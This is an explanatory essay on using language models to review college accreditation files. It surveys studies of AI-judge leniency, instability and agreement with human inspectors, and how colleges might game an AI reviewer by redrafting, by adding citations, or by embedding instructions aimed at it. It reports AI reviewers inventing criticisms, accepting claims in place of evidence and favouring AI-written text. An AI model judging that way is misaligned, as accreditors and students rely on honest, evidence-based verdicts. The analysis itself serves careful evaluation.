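Candidates for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts, must write a judgment as part of their examination. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three language models on this task. The official examining committee gave their judgments 37, 30 and 8 points out of 100, all below the pass mark of 50. GPT-4o, which was given the marking criteria and a correct legal analysis, gave the same judgments 88, 90 and 85.

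The committee and GPT-4o disagreed most on the use of legal provisions, for which the committee gave each judgment 0 points out of 30 and GPT-4o gave each one 28. Their scores for language and style were much closer. The judgments looked professional, and at first glance even the committee thought they were legally sound, but on closer reading it found misapplied provisions and citations of articles that don't exist. A self-study can also be well written and contain errors like these.

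The committee's marks were up to 29 points apart, but GPT-4o's were only 5 apart, so they barely separated a weak judgment from a hopeless one. An accreditor therefore could not correct this leniency by subtracting 50 points from every mark. However, this was one examination question with three answers, and GPT-4o is an old model.

More recent studies find less leniency. On one benchmark in *CalibratedRubric* (2026), human experts gave a positive verdict 47.1% of the time, while language models did so 55.6–62.9% of the time. In *BenGER* (2026), a study of German legal reasoning, an AI marker's average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers' average. The reviewers typically differed by about 24 points on the same answer, so their marks set a demanding standard only when averaged. However, GPT-5.4-mini passed a test of whether it could stand in for an expert only on answers written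 by people, and failed it on answers written by language models. Colleges may now draft their self-studies with AI, so the failure may be the more relevant result.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to fail a criterion when it is uncertain, as Negi and colleagues did in their stricter prompt. This adds no running cost, but it may replace false passes with false fails. An accreditor that used a model as strict as Phi-4 would spend most of its time handling justified objections.

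### Vague criteria

Examiners often mark against a model answer. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, measured how much this helps AI markers. Six inexpensive AI markers graded the same answers to open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, with different amounts of guidance. Reliability, the share of the variation in marks that comes from the answers rather than the choice of marker, was 0.880 with the full rubric and the official model answer. Removing the rubric's criteria and levels made no real difference (0.888), but removing the official answer as well reduced reliability to 0.628 and raised marks by 7% of the maximum.

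With the full rubric, expensive models such as Claude Opus 5 were no more reliable than cheap ones. A better model may therefore do little for an accreditor that already has a clear answer key. Lin had no human markers, so the study is better evidence of when AI markers agree with each other than of when they are right. In the Polish study, GPT-4o had a correct analysis and still marked far too generously.

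Accreditation criteria rarely have an official answer, because nobody can write down in advance what a "meaningful review" by employers looks like at every school. An accreditor could instead give the model several sets of minutes, with the verdicts experienced assessors reached and their reasons. This would take experts' time, and the examples might lead the model to mark down a good school whose committee works in an unusual way.

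Models also agree less when a criterion depends on context. *How Compliant Are GitHub Actions Workflows?* (2026) reports on several models that checked automated software workflows against a list of good practices. The models agreed 91% of the time on whether the workflows were modular but only 55% of the time on security. Their overall Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two assessors, was 0.28. More capable models agree more. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same verdict on 78.5% of criteria when they judged research reports, with a kappa of 0.532.

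One remedy is to find the criteria on which models disagree and rewrite them more clearly. Han and Kim tried this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5. On news summaries, agreement among the models rose by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, but the models' agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general dialogue, neither kind of agreement improved enough to meet the targets Han and Kim had set in advance. The evaluation cost only $237, partly because they used no human verdicts to guide the rewriting. The lack of human verdicts is probably also why the method failed, since five models can agree on a reading of "meaningful" that differs from the accreditor's.

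Human assessors may also know things that the criterion leaves out. For example, people who mark essays by learners of English may compare them with other learners' essays, even if the rubric doesn't tell them to. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that all the language models fell short of human raters in the same direction where scores seemed to depend on such unwritten conventions. Similarly, an experienced visiting team knows how many employers a small rural college can realistically bring to a meeting. An accreditor can write these conventions down for the model once it notices that its assessors have them.

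Another option is to drop the criteria on which models disagree. In *CalibratedRubric*, this raised the models' kappa with human experts from 0.604 to 0.743, but the review covered fewer criteria. The method also needs at least three models. An accreditor can't drop parts of its standard, but it could give the disputed criteria to human reviewers. Those reviewers would still not see the criteria on which all the models agreed but were wrong.

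### Verdicts and reasons that change between runs

A language model can give different answers to the same question because it normally picks each word partly at random. Developers can reduce this variation with a setting called temperature. At 0, the model chooses the most likely word every time. Shergadwala (2026) used this setting in *The Stability Trap*, where four models judged 320 computer-written texts, either performance reviews or career statements. Each model judged each text 90 times against a list of yes-or-no criteria.

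The models' verdicts were the same across runs more than 99% of the time, but their reasons varied much more. For a criterion that limited performance reviews to 200 words, only 19% of a model's runs on average gave the most common reason, because the models kept reporting different word counts. A model might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another and pass the text both times. When the models had to count specific examples of an employee's projects, the reasons matched in 96% of runs.

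Reasons also varied for subjective criteria. When the models judged whether a career statement was "action-oriented", only 35% of runs gave the most common reason, often because the runs quoted different words in the text. This is less worrying than varying word counts, because different quotations can all be good evidence of tone, but a text has only one word count. Shergadwala therefore recommends using code for anything that code can check. The study did not test whether the verdicts were correct, and a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly stable even when it was wrong.

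A school that responds to a finding by correcting the stated problem could still fail if the reviewer would have given a different reason on another day.

Newer models don't always give stable verdicts either. Han and Kim measured disagreement between repeated runs, where 0 means identical scores. On news summaries, it ranged from almost 0 for Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0 to 0.246 for GPT-6 Luna. The models scored the summaries from 1 to 5, which leaves more room for variation than a choice between "met" and "not met". An accreditor could run each review several times and take the most common verdict, but five runs cost five times as much and remove only random errors. In Lin's study, repeated grading did not measurably improve reliability.

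### Combining the verdicts

Suppose that an AI reviewer gives the right verdict on 90% of criteria, about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did at Saha and Shukla's first organisation. In a report on 93 criteria, it will make 93 × 0.1 = 9.3 errors on average. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake on one criterion makes a mistake on another no more or less likely, the chance of a report with no errors is

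0.9^93 ≈ 0.000056, or about 1 in 18,000.

At 99% accuracy, the chance that a report contains no errors would be 39%. The reviewer would need about 99.3% accuracy for half its reports to be error-free.

Errors are unlikely to be independent. A muddled file makes many criteria harder to judge at once, and Saha and Shukla found a difference of almost six points between just two organisations. Suppose the reviewer is right 98% of the time on the half of institutions with clear files and 82% of the time on the half with muddled ones. It still averages 90% accuracy and 9.3 errors per report, but about 1 report in 13 is now free of errors. It makes about two errors on each clear file and about 17 on each muddled one. An accreditor that could recognise the muddled files could assign its human assessors to them.

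Errors may instead depend on the criterion. If the reviewer misjudged the same nine criteria at every institution, its accuracy would again be about 90%, but every report would contain errors. These errors might be easier to handle, because the accreditor could find the nine criteria by comparing a few reports with human verdicts, and then have people judge those criteria at every institution.

The effect of these errors on an institution depends on how the accreditor combines the verdicts. If a college meets 92 of 93 criteria, and a model judges both met and unmet criteria correctly 90% of the time, the model will probably catch the real failure but also wrongly fail about nine other criteria. A human assessor who checks every "not met" verdict has about ten to look at instead of 93, but there is a 10% chance that the real failure is not among them. If nobody checks and the college must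 meet every criterion, it will almost certainly be penalized for things it does properly. Scattered errors would matter much less under a pass mark, such as the one India plans for universities.

Several models could vote on each criterion. If three models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. This reduces the average number of errors from 9.3 to 2.6 but takes about three times as much computation. But models that learned from similar text and read the same passages will often make the same mistakes. Lin found that panels of six AI markers were on average no more reliable than panels of two. If all three models always made the same errors, voting would remove none of the 9.3, and an assessor who saw three matching verdicts would have less reason to check them.

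## Do language models agree with human reviewers of colleges?

Two recent trials compared language models with human reviewers on documents like those colleges prepare for accreditors. Both found agreement of around 90% on simple verdicts. How good that result is depends on how many criteria were unmet and how often two people would agree about the same file. Neither trial had a second human reviewer or panel, so the best evidence on human agreement comes from inspections of schools and hospitals.

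### How often human assessors agree

Ofsted, which inspects schools in England, tested its inspectors' consistency during real inspections in 2015–16 and published the results in *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017). Two inspectors visited each school on the same day and reached separate decisions. The visits were one-day checks on whether schools rated "good" still deserved that rating. Each inspector could confirm the rating or call for a full inspection, either because the school might no longer be good or might now be outstanding.

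The two inspectors made the same choice at 22 of 24 schools, or 92%. Ofsted calculated a weighted kappa of 0.795, and the ordinary kappa from the published results is 0.85. Someone who always confirmed the rating would have matched the lead inspector at only 14 schools, or 58%, so the inspectors were not simply confirming every rating.

The two inspectors did even better on the weakest schools. Full inspections later downgraded six of the 24 schools, and both inspectors had asked for more evidence at all six. They could still have missed other weak schools, because the 13 that both confirmed as good had no full inspection.

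Inspectors agreed less often early in the day. At 20 of the schools, both inspectors wrote down an early view, and these views matched at 15. Their later decisions matched at 18 of the same 20. The early differences often came from how they interpreted the first meeting with the school's leaders, and Ofsted concluded that this meeting alone was not enough for consistent decisions. A self-study is also mostly the leadership's account, so an AI reviewer that reads only the self-study is in much the same position as the inspectors were after that meeting.

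The study probably shows human assessors close to their best. All the schools were larger-than-average primaries with good ratings, and the inspectors were Ofsted's own staff rather than the contractors it also uses. Some pairs didn't stay fully separate. At one school, the two inspectors had to carry out the same activities together, and they discussed whether to call a full inspection. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* reports that two pairs in an earlier pilot each gave a single shared verdict.

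Other research has found less agreement. In Schools Week's *Ofsted's worrying reliability findings won't comfort heads who get the call*, the director of the think tank EDSK wrote that two people observing the same lesson were likely to judge it differently in up to 50% of cases. Yet the 2017 study was still the last published evaluation of Ofsted's grades when Schools Week later published *Ofsted plans more shadow inspections to test consistency*.

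In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) gave people who had recently inspected hospitals for CQC, England's care regulator, a task closer to an AI reviewer's. For each of ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports, 286 people chose one of CQC's four ratings, from inadequate to outstanding, and one of five areas that the extract concerned, such as safety or leadership. Agreement between individuals, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was about 0.79 for the ratings but only 0.34 for the areas, so they could mostly agree on how good the care was but not on which part of the standard it fell under.

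Agreement also depended heavily on the extract. On one extract, 93% of inspectors chose "good", while on another 51% chose "requires improvement" and 48% chose "good". Two inspectors picked at random would agree about the second extract roughly half the time, and no AI reviewer could match more than 51% of them, so a single inspector's verdict is a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer's answer on an extract like this.

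Boyd and colleagues then simulated groups of five inspectors who decided by majority vote. The groups scored 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for areas, so it is better to compare an AI reviewer with a panel than with one person. But even a panel can depart from written policy. One inspector described a discussion of a hospital department that had three "never events", serious errors that should never happen, within six months. A junior doctor could not see how the department could be good, but two senior colleagues gave it credit for what it had done since. CQC's policy was to rate current quality rather than recent action, so an AI reviewer that applied it literally might be right to disagree with the senior doctors.

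Vague descriptions of the ratings make such disagreements more likely. *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission* (Dash, 2024) examined a new CQC framework built around 34 broad statements about good care. The old framework clearly described care at each of the four rating levels, but CQC had not yet written equivalent descriptions for the new one. Dash found that the lack of descriptions led to inconsistent assessments. A manager at a large care company told her that one of a provider's homes could get "requires improvement" and another "outstanding" because of differences as small as signage.

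Dash relied on interviews rather than repeated ratings, and providers have their own reasons to complain about ratings, so we can't tell from the review how large the effect was. CQC evidently accepted the criticism, since it promised in *Our initial response to our public consultation* to bring back descriptions of all four levels. Accreditors have met the same problem. After reviewers from Japan, Taiwan and Thailand jointly accredited a Thai university, the Thai participants suggested a shared rubric to reduce subjectivity, according to an article in *University Evaluation Review*, a journal from Japan's university accreditor, JUAA.

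An accreditor can also put too much weight on agreement between reviewers. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) accepted that a fixed list of yes-or-no questions might make two teams agree more often, but argued that most people would not want to judge education by a multiple-choice test. An accreditor that chose its criteria by how well an AI reviewer agreed with people on them would be similarly tempted to favour yes-or-no questions.

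### Two chatbots and a fictitious degree programme

In *Can AI Evaluate Assessment?*, Green, Bao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 and Microsoft's Copilot Pro on the annual reports in which many American degree programmes set out what their students should learn, how they measure this and what they have changed as a result. SACSCOC, the southern US accreditor, expects colleges to have this evidence. James Madison University in Virginia, where three of the four authors work, used to spend at least 1,000 staff hours a year reviewing about 120 such reports, or roughly eight hours each.

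For the test, the researchers invented a degree in Survival Studies and wrote three versions of its report. The strong version had clear learning outcomes, measures that matched them and specific improvements based on the results. The moderate version was worded more vaguely and did not show which measure belonged to which outcome. In the weak version, one outcome listed for students was about the faculty, the table of measures was missing, and the improvement plan was "We need to recruit better students".

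A human expert judged each version twice, once with a checklist of three pass-or-fail items and once with a rubric of seven criteria, each scored from 1 to 4. ChatGPT and Copilot then did the same five times, starting a new chat each time. Of the resulting 300 scores, 59% matched the expert's. Agreement on the checklist was 87% for ChatGPT and 89% for Copilot, but on the rubric it was 44% and 50%.

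Green and colleagues conclude that AI is a more promising assistant when it uses a simple checklist, although they note that chance inflates agreement on pass-or-fail items. Correcting for chance removes nearly all of the checklist's advantage. The last two columns below are calculated from their published tables. The "best fixed answer" is the agreement a program would get by giving every item the same score, a pass on the checklist or a 3 on the rubric.

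| | Scores that match the expert's | Agreement | Best fixed answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, checklist | 40 of 45 | 89% | 89% | 0 |
| ChatGPT, checklist | 39 of 45 | 87% | 89% | 0.18 |
| Copilot, rubric | 52 of 105 | 50% | 38% | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT, rubric | 46 of 105 | 44% | 38% | 0.15 |

The expert gave a failing mark to only one of the nine checklist items, the weak report's use of its results. Copilot passed all nine in every run, so it agreed with the expert on eight of nine (89%), as would a system that approved everything automatically. Its kappa is 0 because the agreement expected by chance is also 89%.

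ChatGPT failed that item in one run out of five. It also wrongly failed two other items in the weak report, once each. Counting the expert's verdicts once for each run, the expert passed 40 of 45 items and ChatGPT passed 42, which gives

chance agreement = (40/45 × 42/45) + (5/45 × 3/45) = 0.837

kappa = (0.867 − 0.837) / (1 − 0.837) ≈ 0.18.

ChatGPT therefore had slightly lower agreement than Copilot, even though it was the only one to catch the failure. Its false-pass rate was 80% and Copilot's was 100%, but both figures come from one item in one report. Five runs show how consistently a chatbot judges that item, but give little evidence of how it would judge other failures.

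Many of the chatbots' rubric scores were one point away from the expert's. Weighted kappa, which counts small disagreements less than large ones, was 0.30 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Copilot. Ofsted's inspectors had a weighted kappa of 0.795 on their own task. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap is large.

Both chatbots put the three versions in the right order, but their scores were closer together than the expert's. The expert's average rubric score fell from 3.9 for the strong report to 2.1 for the weak one, while ChatGPT's fell from 3.4 to 2.6 and Copilot's from 3.7 to 2.9. With a pass mark of 2.5, the weak report would fail on the expert's scores and pass on either chatbot's. Scores like these could help an accreditor decide which reports a person should read first, but they are much less suitable for deciding which reports pass.

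Similar averages can also hide a lot of disagreement. ChatGPT gave the moderate report an average of 3.03, almost the same as the expert's 3.0, but only 10 of its 35 scores matched the expert's. It was too harsh on the learning outcomes and too generous about how the programme measured them.

The chatbots' reasons were often worse than their scores. ChatGPT once marked down the strong report for two vague learning outcomes that did not appear in any of the three versions. In one run, Copilot gave the weak report full marks for interpreting its results, but its reasons all came from a different section. Both accepted an exit interview as a "direct" measure of learning because the report called it one, although an interview records what students say about their learning rather than what they can do. Both also tended to treat any mention of change as proof that the programme had acted on its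 results.

Some of the matching scores were also given for bad reasons. The chatbots claimed that all three versions matched outcomes to measures, but the expert correctly noticed that two did not. Percent agreement still counted this as a success if the scores happened to match. A programme that received the chatbot's comments would not learn what to fix.

The planted faults are a strength of this study, because the researchers knew the weak report was weak without relying on the expert's verdict. But the study is small, with one invented programme and one expert, whose scores another expert might have disputed. The chatbots were free versions from autumn 2025 that received no worked examples, and newer models would probably do better. ChatGPT and Copilot are also not fully independent tests, since Copilot often runs on the same OpenAI models as ChatGPT.

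### A parallel audit in Ontario

The Ontario College Quality Assurance Service audits the province's 24 public colleges. The colleges also run and fund the service, according to INQAAHE, an international network of similar agencies, which assessed it in *International Standards and Guidelines Review* (2026). In its 2024–25 audits, the service had an AI reviewer judge a real college alongside the usual human panel. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Institutional Quality-Assurance Audits* (Belfer, Murgatroyd and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Three of its four authors work for the service.

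Three experienced reviewers and an AI reviewer based on ChatGPT 4.1 worked separately on the same evidence, which included about 400 files. Each then decided whether the college met, partially met or did not meet each of 30 requirements. The human panel interviewed staff, students and managers by video, and the AI reviewer received transcripts and summaries of the interviews. Because people had chosen the questions, the trial tested whether a model can interpret the evidence from an audit, not whether it can carry one out.

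In the full results, which JUAA published in its journal, the human panel and the AI reviewer gave the same verdict on 28 of the 30 requirements, or 93%. Both judged 27 requirements met and one partially met. On the other two, the panel chose "partially met" and the AI reviewer chose "met". Belfer and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called Gwet's AC1. They describe the result, 0.924, as almost perfect.

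Cohen's kappa for the same verdicts is only 0.47, compared with 0.924 for AC1. The gap arises because the two statistics estimate chance agreement differently. When nearly every verdict is "met", the estimate is high under kappa (87% here) and low under AC1 (12%). AC1 is a reasonable choice, because kappa can make two assessors who agree on almost everything look no better than chance. But a program that approved all 30 requirements would have matched the panel on 27 of them and scored about 0.89 on AC1, so AC1 barely distinguishes this AI reviewer from automatic approval.

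Ontario's 93% agreement is only three points above the 90% that giving the most common verdict every time would have scored. Ofsted's inspectors achieved 92% in a study where the same method would have scored 58%.

The human panel found three requirements that the college did not fully meet, and the AI reviewer passed two of them. With only three cases, the 95% confidence interval for its false-pass rate runs from about 9% to 99%. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 5%, an accreditor would need the AI reviewer to catch about 59 unmet requirements without missing one. At three per college, that would mean auditing 20 of Ontario's 24 colleges. Planting faults in copies of real files, much as Green and colleagues did with their invented programme, would be much quicker.

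The two missed problems seem to have involved the difference between having a procedure and following it. The human panel and the AI reviewer agreed that the college had formal ways to tell people what it expected of them, but only the panel noticed that some teachers, programme coordinators and students lacked information they needed for their roles. Belfer and colleagues suggest that the AI reviewer, which had only transcripts of the conversations, missed changes of emphasis and other cues. It may also have given more weight to hundreds of files about how communication should work than to a few remarks that it had not worked. A second AI run without the policy documents could have helped distinguish these explanations.

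Belfer and colleagues estimate that each panel member spends 62 hours reading the documents. In the trial, the AI reviewer took less than two hours, but staff spent many extra hours giving it access to the files and sorting them by requirement. They don't report a total for this extra work, so the net time saved is unclear. By sorting the files, staff also did part of the search for evidence.

### What the reviewers wrote

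Requirement 3.3 closely resembles ACCSC's employer rule. It requires an Ontario college to have an appropriate advisory committee for each programme, and the committee must have a real chance to influence the programme's relevance and quality. Both the human panel and the AI reviewer judged this requirement met, but they gave different reasons.

The AI reviewer cited a document from the college's governing board as confirmation that the committees were meeting. The document listed the committees and noted that each met at least twice a year. The reviewer then wrote that the committees' advice had changed the curriculum, but also that "specifics in the minutes are limited". In place of specifics, it wrote that it was "standard practice" for such discussions to lead to recommendations.

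This may well be true of advisory committees in general, but it is not evidence about this college. When a college has to prove that it meets a standard, minutes that record little should count against it, or at least lead the reviewer to question a committee member. The AI reviewer's verdict was still counted as one of the 28 agreements.

The human panel had interviewed committee members and teachers, and mentioned training for new members and a scorecard that the board reviews every year. This is better evidence that the committees were active. But the panel also wrote that advice from industry "directly impacts program direction" without giving an example, so readers have to trust that the interviews supported this. The AI reviewer's paragraph is easier to check, and readers can see the problem only because the model mentioned the thin minutes.

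In February 2026, the Ontario service showed other agencies more of these passages in INQAAHE's *AI Integration in Quality Assurance Audits* (2026). Requirement 2.1 asks colleges to build their programmes around clear learning outcomes. In one pair of passages on this requirement, the text that appears to be the human panel's mostly lists policies and offices, including one policy that was still a draft. The AI reviewer's text refers to review files for a project management programme and a published course outline for an advertising programme, which are better evidence of what the college actually does.

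The slides also compare the AI and human reviews' overall conclusions about a college, apparently not the one in the published trial. Both reviews found that it met all six standards and graded it "Mature Effort". This is some evidence that the AI reviewer doesn't wrongly fail colleges, but it doesn't show much about whether it can catch a failing one, since a reviewer that approved every college would also have agreed on all six standards.

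The human panel and the AI reviewer differed more in their advice than in their verdicts. The panel praised the college's teaching centre, the way it hires and trains new teachers, and the commitment of its staff. The AI reviewer praised some of the same things, but its recommendations were mostly about records. It recommended timestamps, fuller files for programme reviews and better tracking of whether the college had completed planned actions, partly to "improve auditability". Some of this could help the college notice unfinished work, but much of it would mainly help the next person who reads the file.

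### Four AI tools and three colleges

The same INQAAHE slides describe an experiment without a human panel. The Ontario service had four AI tools each rank three colleges' submissions on requirement 1.1, which concerns the governing board's responsibility for quality.

| Rank | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | College A | College B | College B | Colleges A and B |
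| 2 | College B | College A | College C | College C |
| 3 | College C | College C | College A | |

Three of the tools ranked College C last, so the rankings are not random. But ChatGPT ranked College A first, while Copilot ranked it last. The colleges' order would hardly matter if all three had comfortably met the requirement, because an accreditor only decides whether each college passes. However, the tools also disagreed about whether College C met the requirement, with ChatGPT rating it "partially met" and Copilot rating it "met".

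The slides give no human verdict, so we can't tell from them which tool was right. The service points out that human auditors also vary in how much evidence they want, and the research on hospital inspectors supports this. But an accreditor can at least train its auditors together and have them discuss difficult cases. If the accreditor switched from Copilot to ChatGPT between two audits, College C could lose its "met" verdict even though neither the college nor the standard had changed. The service has decided not to give its auditors AI for now, partly because it fears they would rely on it too much.

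The reasons given for the rankings are more worrying than the disagreement. Copilot ranked College B above College A, citing B's "extensive linked evidence" and describing A's evidence as less diverse. ChatGPT ranked College A above College B because A's text cited minutes with dates and page numbers. It described College B as "slightly less traceable on its face" and College C as the least traceable of the three, because C relied on narrative claims and links.

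It is reasonable to want clear references, since they let an auditor check a claim quickly. But ChatGPT wrote that College C's evidence might be adequate if the linked minutes, policy and reports contained what the college said they did. It judged how the submission read, apparently without checking those documents. College C could probably have earned a better verdict by copying dates and page numbers from its minutes into the text, even if its board had done nothing differently.

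## How can an institution write its documents to suit an AI reviewer?

Tailoring means shaping documents to raise the reviewer's score without changing practice to match. One mild form is copying dates from real minutes into a self-study, as College C could have done. Tailoring ranges from adding a better index to forging minutes, and accreditors encourage some of the milder forms.

### Where does good presentation end?

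The least controversial way to tailor a document is to make real evidence easier to find. In slides for a workshop on self-studies, ABET (2019), which accredits engineering programmes, taught colleges to choose information with the evaluator's needs in mind. The accompanying workbook, the Engineering Accreditation Commission's *Self-Study Report Development Workshop* (2019), aims for a report that lets the evaluator find the necessary information "without looking hard for it".

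AI can do much of this work. *How AI is Rewriting the Accreditation Story* (2025) describes presentations by Excelsior University and Queens College on using AI to sort documents for MSCHE, another American college accreditor. The tools label each document by standard, date and type of evidence, and can show when one document supports several standards. By this account, colleges usually have the evidence but scatter it across departments and label it inconsistently. If a school has held its employer meeting but the minutes are in somebody's email, a tool that finds them makes the verdict more accurate.

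A school can also repeat the wording of the standard, as Platt College does in its policy. This helps any reviewer match a passage to a criterion, and probably helps an AI reviewer's document search most. Repeating the wording is harmless when the school's records support it. But a school that writes "employers conduct a meaningful review" above four lines of minutes has only added a claim, which an AI reviewer may mistake for evidence.

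The most disputed way to tailor documents is to redraft them repeatedly against a model similar to the reviewer. A school can give a chatbot the standard and a draft, then revise the draft until the chatbot's verdict is "met". At least one conference session for teacher-training programmes has offered to cover drafting self-studies with AI and simulating the evaluation. Used well, this resembles asking a colleague to read the draft. If the chatbot points out that nothing shows who attended a meeting, and the school adds the attendance list, the accreditor gets a better file.

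The school could instead leave the evidence alone and keep changing the sentences. Suppose that an AI reviewer wrongly passes 10% of the drafts a school might write about an unmet criterion, and that each draft is an independent attempt. The chance that at least one of 20 drafts passes is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88, or 88%.

Real drafts resemble each other, so the chance would be lower. But Shergadwala found that verdicts can be very stable between runs, so if the accreditor uses the same model and instructions as the institution, the winning draft will probably get the same verdict again.

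It seems fair to allow redrafting that adds or clarifies evidence and to object to redrafting that only searches for phrases that win approval, but the accreditor sees only the final draft. A disclosure rule such as the one NECHE has proposed might reveal that a college used a chatbot in this way, but would not settle whether this was fair.

Invented evidence, such as minutes of a meeting that never happened, is illegitimate whether a person or an AI writes it. AI makes it easier to invent evidence by accident, because a model asked to improve a paragraph may add invented facts. Text meant to instruct the AI reviewer rather than inform it is also illegitimate, because it interferes with the review.

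### The incentive to tailor

Computer scientists study this kind of behaviour as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes it as a game between a Jury, which publishes a rule for accepting people, and a Contestant, who sees the rule and can change what the Jury observes. In the paper's example, the number of books in a family's home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school used that number to select pupils, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads. The paper defines gaming as using methods that are "not dishonest or against the rules" but give an unintended advantage, a definition that fits redrafting better than forgery.

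In their game a Contestant pays for a change only if it costs less than acceptance is worth. A simple version for accreditation needs five quantities. A college's true quality is *q* points out of 100, and the pass mark is *t*. Tailoring adds *g* points at a cost of *c* per point, and passing is worth *B*, in the same units as the cost. A college below the pass mark needs *g* = *t* − *q* extra points, which cost *c*(*t* − *q*). Tailoring is worthwhile as long as this is no more than *B*, so the lowest quality that passes is

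*q* = *t* − *B*/*c*.

If the pass mark is 70, passing is worth 20 to a college, and each point added to its score costs 2, colleges with a quality of 60 or more will pass. If AI halves that cost to 1, colleges with a quality as low as 50 will pass, even though neither the colleges nor the standard has changed.

The accreditor could respond by raising the pass mark. If it wants only colleges of quality 70 or more and tailoring costs 1 per point, it can set the pass mark at 90, since 90 − 20 = 70. This works only if tailoring costs every college the same. The table gives the lowest quality that passes when costs differ.

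| Pass mark | College that tailors at a cost of 1 per point | College that tailors at a cost of 2 per point | College that does not tailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| 80 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| 90 | 70 | 80 | 90 |

If the pass mark is 90, a college of quality 85 that writes a plain, honest self-study fails, while a college of quality 70 that spends 20 on tailoring passes. The better college must spend at least 5 on tailoring to pass, even though it already deserved to.

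Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*. They define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that people who deserve to be accepted would have to incur to be accepted. Under fairly mild assumptions about costs, any rule that is more accurate than the best rule that ignores gaming also increases this burden. The burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups, and the gap grows as accuracy increases. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend weighing accuracy against burden instead of maximising accuracy.

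Small colleges may be at a disadvantage because they have fewer staff to write self-studies. AI could help them, since a chatbot subscription costs far less than a consultant. It could also widen the gap if richer colleges pay for better models or employ someone to redraft full-time.

The simple model exaggerates how much tailoring can achieve, because it sets no limit on the points a college can gain. It implies that even a terrible college would pass if tailoring cost almost nothing. In practice, rewriting can raise the score of a file with no substance only so far. If tailoring can add at most 8 points, no college below 62 can reach a pass mark of 70, however cheap writing becomes. Once AI has made writing cheap, the maximum gain therefore matters more than the cost.

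### Companies that write for machines

The best evidence that organisations change their documents for machine readers comes from American companies' annual and quarterly reports. *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that programs made 39% of all downloads of these reports in 2003 and 78% in 2016. Machine downloads rose from about 361,000 to around 165 million.

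Cao and colleagues, in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used machine downloads of a company's filings to estimate how much the company could expect machines to read them. They then used a change in how the machines read. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that sound negative in a financial report, and investors' software began to use it. An older Harvard list covers negative words in general.

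After 2011, companies that expected many machine readers cut their use of negative words on the finance list, relative to negative words that appeared only on the Harvard list. If the cause were simply better news, they should have used fewer words of both kinds. This comparison makes the study much more convincing than a simple correlation, although the researchers could not randomly assign machine readers to companies.

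The effect was small. When the machine share of a company's downloads was one standard deviation higher, the share of words that were on the finance list of negative words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about 50 words in a report of 50,000. The effect was stronger for companies with more to gain, such as those that needed outside financing, and for companies with less to lose, such as those with a lower risk of lawsuits. The simple model predicts the same pattern, since a larger *B* or a smaller *c* makes more tailoring worthwhile.

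The companies also made their reports easier for software to process, for instance by tagging tables so that a program could recognise them. When expected machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, this kind of readability was 0.24 standard deviations higher. The same incentive seems to have led companies both to improve their presentation and to avoid listed words, which is closer to gaming.

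Colleges seeking accreditation have a similar incentive, but the effect may differ in size. The software that used the word list mostly counted words, so a company could improve its score by replacing a word with a near-synonym. A language model also takes context into account, so this would probably not work on it. But a college can often test its drafts on the model the accreditor uses, or a closely related one, and get comments as well as a score.

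### Do models score AI-written text higher?

A college that drafts its self-study with AI may gain an advantage without trying to. Laurito and colleagues (2025) had five language models choose between two descriptions of the same thing, one written by a person and one by a model. The descriptions covered 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and the models saw each pair in both orders. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, rebuilt the results from almost 22,000 valid choices.

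The models chose the AI-written product description 26 to 59 percentage points more often than people who judged the same descriptions. The gap was widest for descriptions by GPT-4, which people chose 36% of the time and the five models chose 77% to 95% of the time. Averaged over all combinations of writer and judge, the models chose AI-written text about 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for paper abstracts. A self-study resembles an abstract more than an advertisement, so the 61% figure may be the most relevant to accreditors.

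The judges included the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and they had to choose one text from each pair. An accreditor's reviewer usually considers one college at a time and can rate both a good file and a better-written one "met". Żatuchin found no detectable extra preference for a model's own writing in these data, so a draft that one model rates highly will probably do well with others, and a college can tailor its documents without knowing which model the accreditor uses.

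*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, 2026) used newer judges and a proper rubric to assess research proposals. For each of eight real research ideas, a researcher and three AI systems each wrote a one-page plan to the same template. ChatGPT corrected the researchers' grammar so that spelling mistakes would not reveal which plans were theirs. Four experienced scientists and two AI reviewers then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects, without knowing who had written them.

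| Reviewer | Average for human-written plans | Average for AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Four scientists | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 3.47 | 4.41 |

If the pass mark were 4, either AI reviewer would pass the average AI-written plan and fail the average human-written plan, while the scientists would fail both. The AI reviewers rated the average AI-written plan above the researcher's plan for all eight ideas, but the scientists did so for only three.

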